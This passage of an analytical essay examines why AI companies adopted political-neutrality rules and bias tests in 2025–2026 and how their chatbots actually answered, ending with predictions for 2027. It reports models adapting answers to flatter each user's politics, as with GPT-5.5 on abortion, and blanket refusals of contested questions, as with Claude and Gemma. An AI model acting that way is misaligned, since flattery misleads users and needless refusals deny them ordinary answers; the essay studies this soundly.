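| April 2025 | Meta announces fewer refusals and less lean in Llama 4 |
| July 2025 | Trump's purchasing order sets conditions for federal models |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes its first political bias score |
| October–November 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic publish bias tests |
| December 2025 | The budget office tells agencies how to apply the order |

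OpenAI and Meta changed their stated policies before any federal rule required it. The January order set no terms for vendors, and the July order came after the changes, so compliance with it can't be the reason for them. But the companies may have acted on what they expected, since by February 2025 it was easy to guess what the new administration thought of liberal chatbots.

Anthropic's dates are harder to explain as a response to Trump. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, points to a company post from February 2024 about testing models for "misinformation and bias" before that year's elections. The post confirms that Anthropic was working on the subject under Biden, but not that it had already written the traits it later published. Fortune corrected the article because an earlier version misstated both the timeline and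 the motive for the training.

The published tests are much more consistent with government pressure than with staff opinion. Three companies released measurements of political bias within four months of the purchasing order, and two of them, OpenAI and xAI, had never published a dedicated test before.

### The same order, different companies

The purchasing order applied equally to every company that wanted to sell models to the government, so it can't by itself explain why the companies responded so differently. Anthropic kept publishing even-handedness scores through 2026. xAI signed a government-wide agreement and soon afterward stopped reporting a bias score for months.

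Unequal political pressure on Anthropic and xAI could explain the contrast. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Roytburg attributes the attacks partly to the company's warnings about AI safety, its Democratic-leaning investors and its limits on some police uses of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors had given Democrats more than $174 million in recent elections, by the Washington Examiner's count, though the administration still approved the company as a vendor in 2025. Anthropic had a lot to gain from a test that showed it to be fair, much more than xAI, whose owner had helped fund Trump's election.

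The business explanation fits what the companies published but fits poorly with what their chatbots said. If government pressure had shaped the answers, chatbots across the industry should have moved to the right, but Brookings found no meaningful move in 2025 except in Grok. Weekly tests found only a small drift to the right, and OpenAI's models moved left on the Political Compass, the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI were trying to please the administration.

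### Users, customers and the companies' own explanation

OpenAI and Anthropic say neutrality earns trust on both sides, and Hall's study supports this claim. People were more likely to trust neutral answers, and said they were more likely to consider using the model that produced them, as Harrison reports. A company that sells to both parties could therefore choose neutrality for purely commercial reasons.

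Business customers probably want neutral answers even more. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website gains nothing if the chatbot tells customers what to think about abortion. Consistent with this, the Grok that xAI sold to businesses in 2025 gave much more neutral answers than the Grok on X, although Elon Musk owned both. xAI may have left out the consumer instructions without thinking about politics, but the business product still ended up closer to what a cautious buyer would want.

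There is less evidence that the public judges AI companies by how their chatbots lean. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, according to Axios (2026), which publishes the ranking with the Harris Poll. Most tests over those two years found that OpenAI's models leaned left, so if people mainly judged the company by ChatGPT's politics, Republicans should have liked it less than Democrats did. People's opinions of AI in general and of who gets on with Trump probably matter more. Companies with smaller partisan gaps generally scored higher overall, which gives executives a reason to stay out of partisan fights. This doesn't show that balanced answers raise the score.

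Demand also doesn't always favour neutrality. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a company that trains on those ratings may get a chatbot that tells liberals and conservatives different things. GPT-5.5 did roughly that in Timoneda's abortion conversations. Demand could therefore produce either a neutral chatbot or a flattering one, and the demand explanation is hard to refute unless its supporters specify which they expect.

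### The cost of an answer

Timoneda's theory combines several of these explanations. When a user asks whether abortion should be legal, a model can answer, agree with the user or refuse, and each option has a drawback for the developer. Someone can quote a direct answer as the company's position, and a model that gives thousands of acceptable answers will occasionally give a terrible one. Agreeing with each user avoids an argument but looks like manipulation once people compare their conversations. Refusing avoids both problems but makes the product less useful.

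The risk to a company depends on the subject. Agreeing about pineapple on pizza carries no risk, so every model should do it. On climate change, a developer can defend a firm answer by pointing to the evidence. On abortion, almost any clear answer looks partisan, so companies should differ most there.

They also depend on the company. A partisan answer hurts a company more if hundreds of millions of people might see it, or if a government punishes it. Timoneda also uses a company's goals to predict how its models will lean. xAI presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants, so Grok should favour conservatives. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised neutrality, so their models should treat both sides alike.

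All six models went along with the user about pizza but differed widely on abortion, where Grok favoured conservatives. DeepSeek's model refused most questions about abortion but readily answered those about Catalan independence, adapting to each user. Claude refused questions about independence 96% of the time and treated its supporters and opponents alike.

The predictions about neutrality failed. GPT-5.5 adapted to both sides but gave liberals a strongly liberal answer and conservatives a compromise. Claude answered strong conservatives far more often than anyone else. The argument about size also failed. OpenAI has one of the most widely used chatbots, so it should have been among the most cautious, yet GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion far more often than the other five models. The consumer app might have been more cautious than the API version that Timoneda tested.

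A more basic difficulty is that nobody outside a company can observe these costs, so the theory can account for either a refusal or an answer by assuming that the alternative was too expensive. Timoneda accepts that the theory predicts large differences on contested subjects but mostly does not predict which behaviour each developer will choose. It therefore describes the companies' options better than it explains their decisions.

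Under the theory, company rules mainly govern direct answers, because people quote those, and have less effect on the rest of a model's output. This idea deserves more testing. Google's Gemma 4 refused every direct question about abortion, but in its replies to the user's earlier remarks, it leaned towards strongly liberal users, averaging 6.0, 6.5 and then 7.0 on the ten-point scale before returning to 5. Timoneda hadn't planned this analysis. If the result holds up, Google's training suppressed the opinion in direct answers but left some of the underlying lean in place.

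### Rules and answers may have different causes

A company's rules and its chatbot's answers may have different causes. Executives can rewrite the rules in response to the news, while the answers depend much more on training.

Business conditions explain the companies' documents fairly well. OpenAI and Meta began to talk about open debate and fewer refusals soon after Trump, who had complained about censorship, took office, and bias tests appeared soon after he told agencies to buy neutral models. The best objection is that OpenAI's rules on contested questions were already two-sided in May 2024, and Anthropic was working on even-handedness around then, so the new government may have affected the timing and language of these changes more than their aim.

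Inertia in training explains the answers better, at least outside xAI. It predicts a left lean that persists through changes of government, and shifts that don't match any announcement, such as the large swings between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in how evenly OpenAI's models treated paired requests. It can't explain Gemini's two-sided answers, which are so consistent that Google must have trained the model to give them or instructed it to. Inertia also doesn't explain why other companies haven't copied Google.

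After November 2024, the government, the executives' public loyalties and the commercial risk of offending conservatives all changed in the same direction within a few months, so their effects are impossible to separate by timing alone. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because there are only five. Separating the effects would require evidence that outsiders don't have: dated drafts of the rules, instructions to raters, results of bias tests that companies chose not to publish, and records of what officials asked for.

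### What to expect in 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Musk will still own xAI, the companies will employ the same kinds of people, and the training data will be much the same. Political pressure will be the main thing to change, so 2027 will be a useful test of whether defaults follow business conditions or staff opinion.

| Explanation | Rules and announcements in 2027 | Chatbots' answers in 2027 |
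|---|---|---|
| Staff opinion | No change because of the election | The lean persists, unless a company replaces many of the people who shape its models |
| Owner's opinion | xAI keeps attacking "woke" AI, while other companies go their own way | Grok stays to the right of its rivals and changes when Musk objects to an answer |
| Government pressure | Companies keep their promises of neutrality and add others that appeal to Democrats, for example on discrimination or election facts | Several companies' models move left at about the same time |
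| Demand | Companies keep advertising neutrality to both parties | More two-sided answers, or more answers that adapt to the user |
| Inertia in training | New wording has little effect on answers | Shifts come with new models, some to the left and some to the right |

The test is weaker for government pressure than it looks, because Trump remains president until January 2029 and his appointees will still run the agencies that buy models and control exports. Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, but it can't easily repeal his orders over his veto. If chatbots don't move left, companies may have concluded that the White House still matters more than Congress. Several companies' chatbots moving left at the same time, without new models to explain it, would be much stronger evidence.

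The budget office's memo on neutral models comes up for renewal in December 2027, which will offer another test if it lapses. If companies stop publishing bias scores, they were probably publishing them for the government. If they continue, the claim that neutrality is good for business will be more convincing.

Congress might also uncover some of the missing evidence. The law firm Holland & Knight has warned companies that Democrats may investigate "communications and activities between the Trump Administration and private companies", according to Tech Policy Press' *Don't Trust Trump, Don't Trust Big Tech*. If those communications include requests about chatbots' answers, they would be better evidence of motives than more political quizzes. The quizzes are still worth running before January to give later researchers a baseline.
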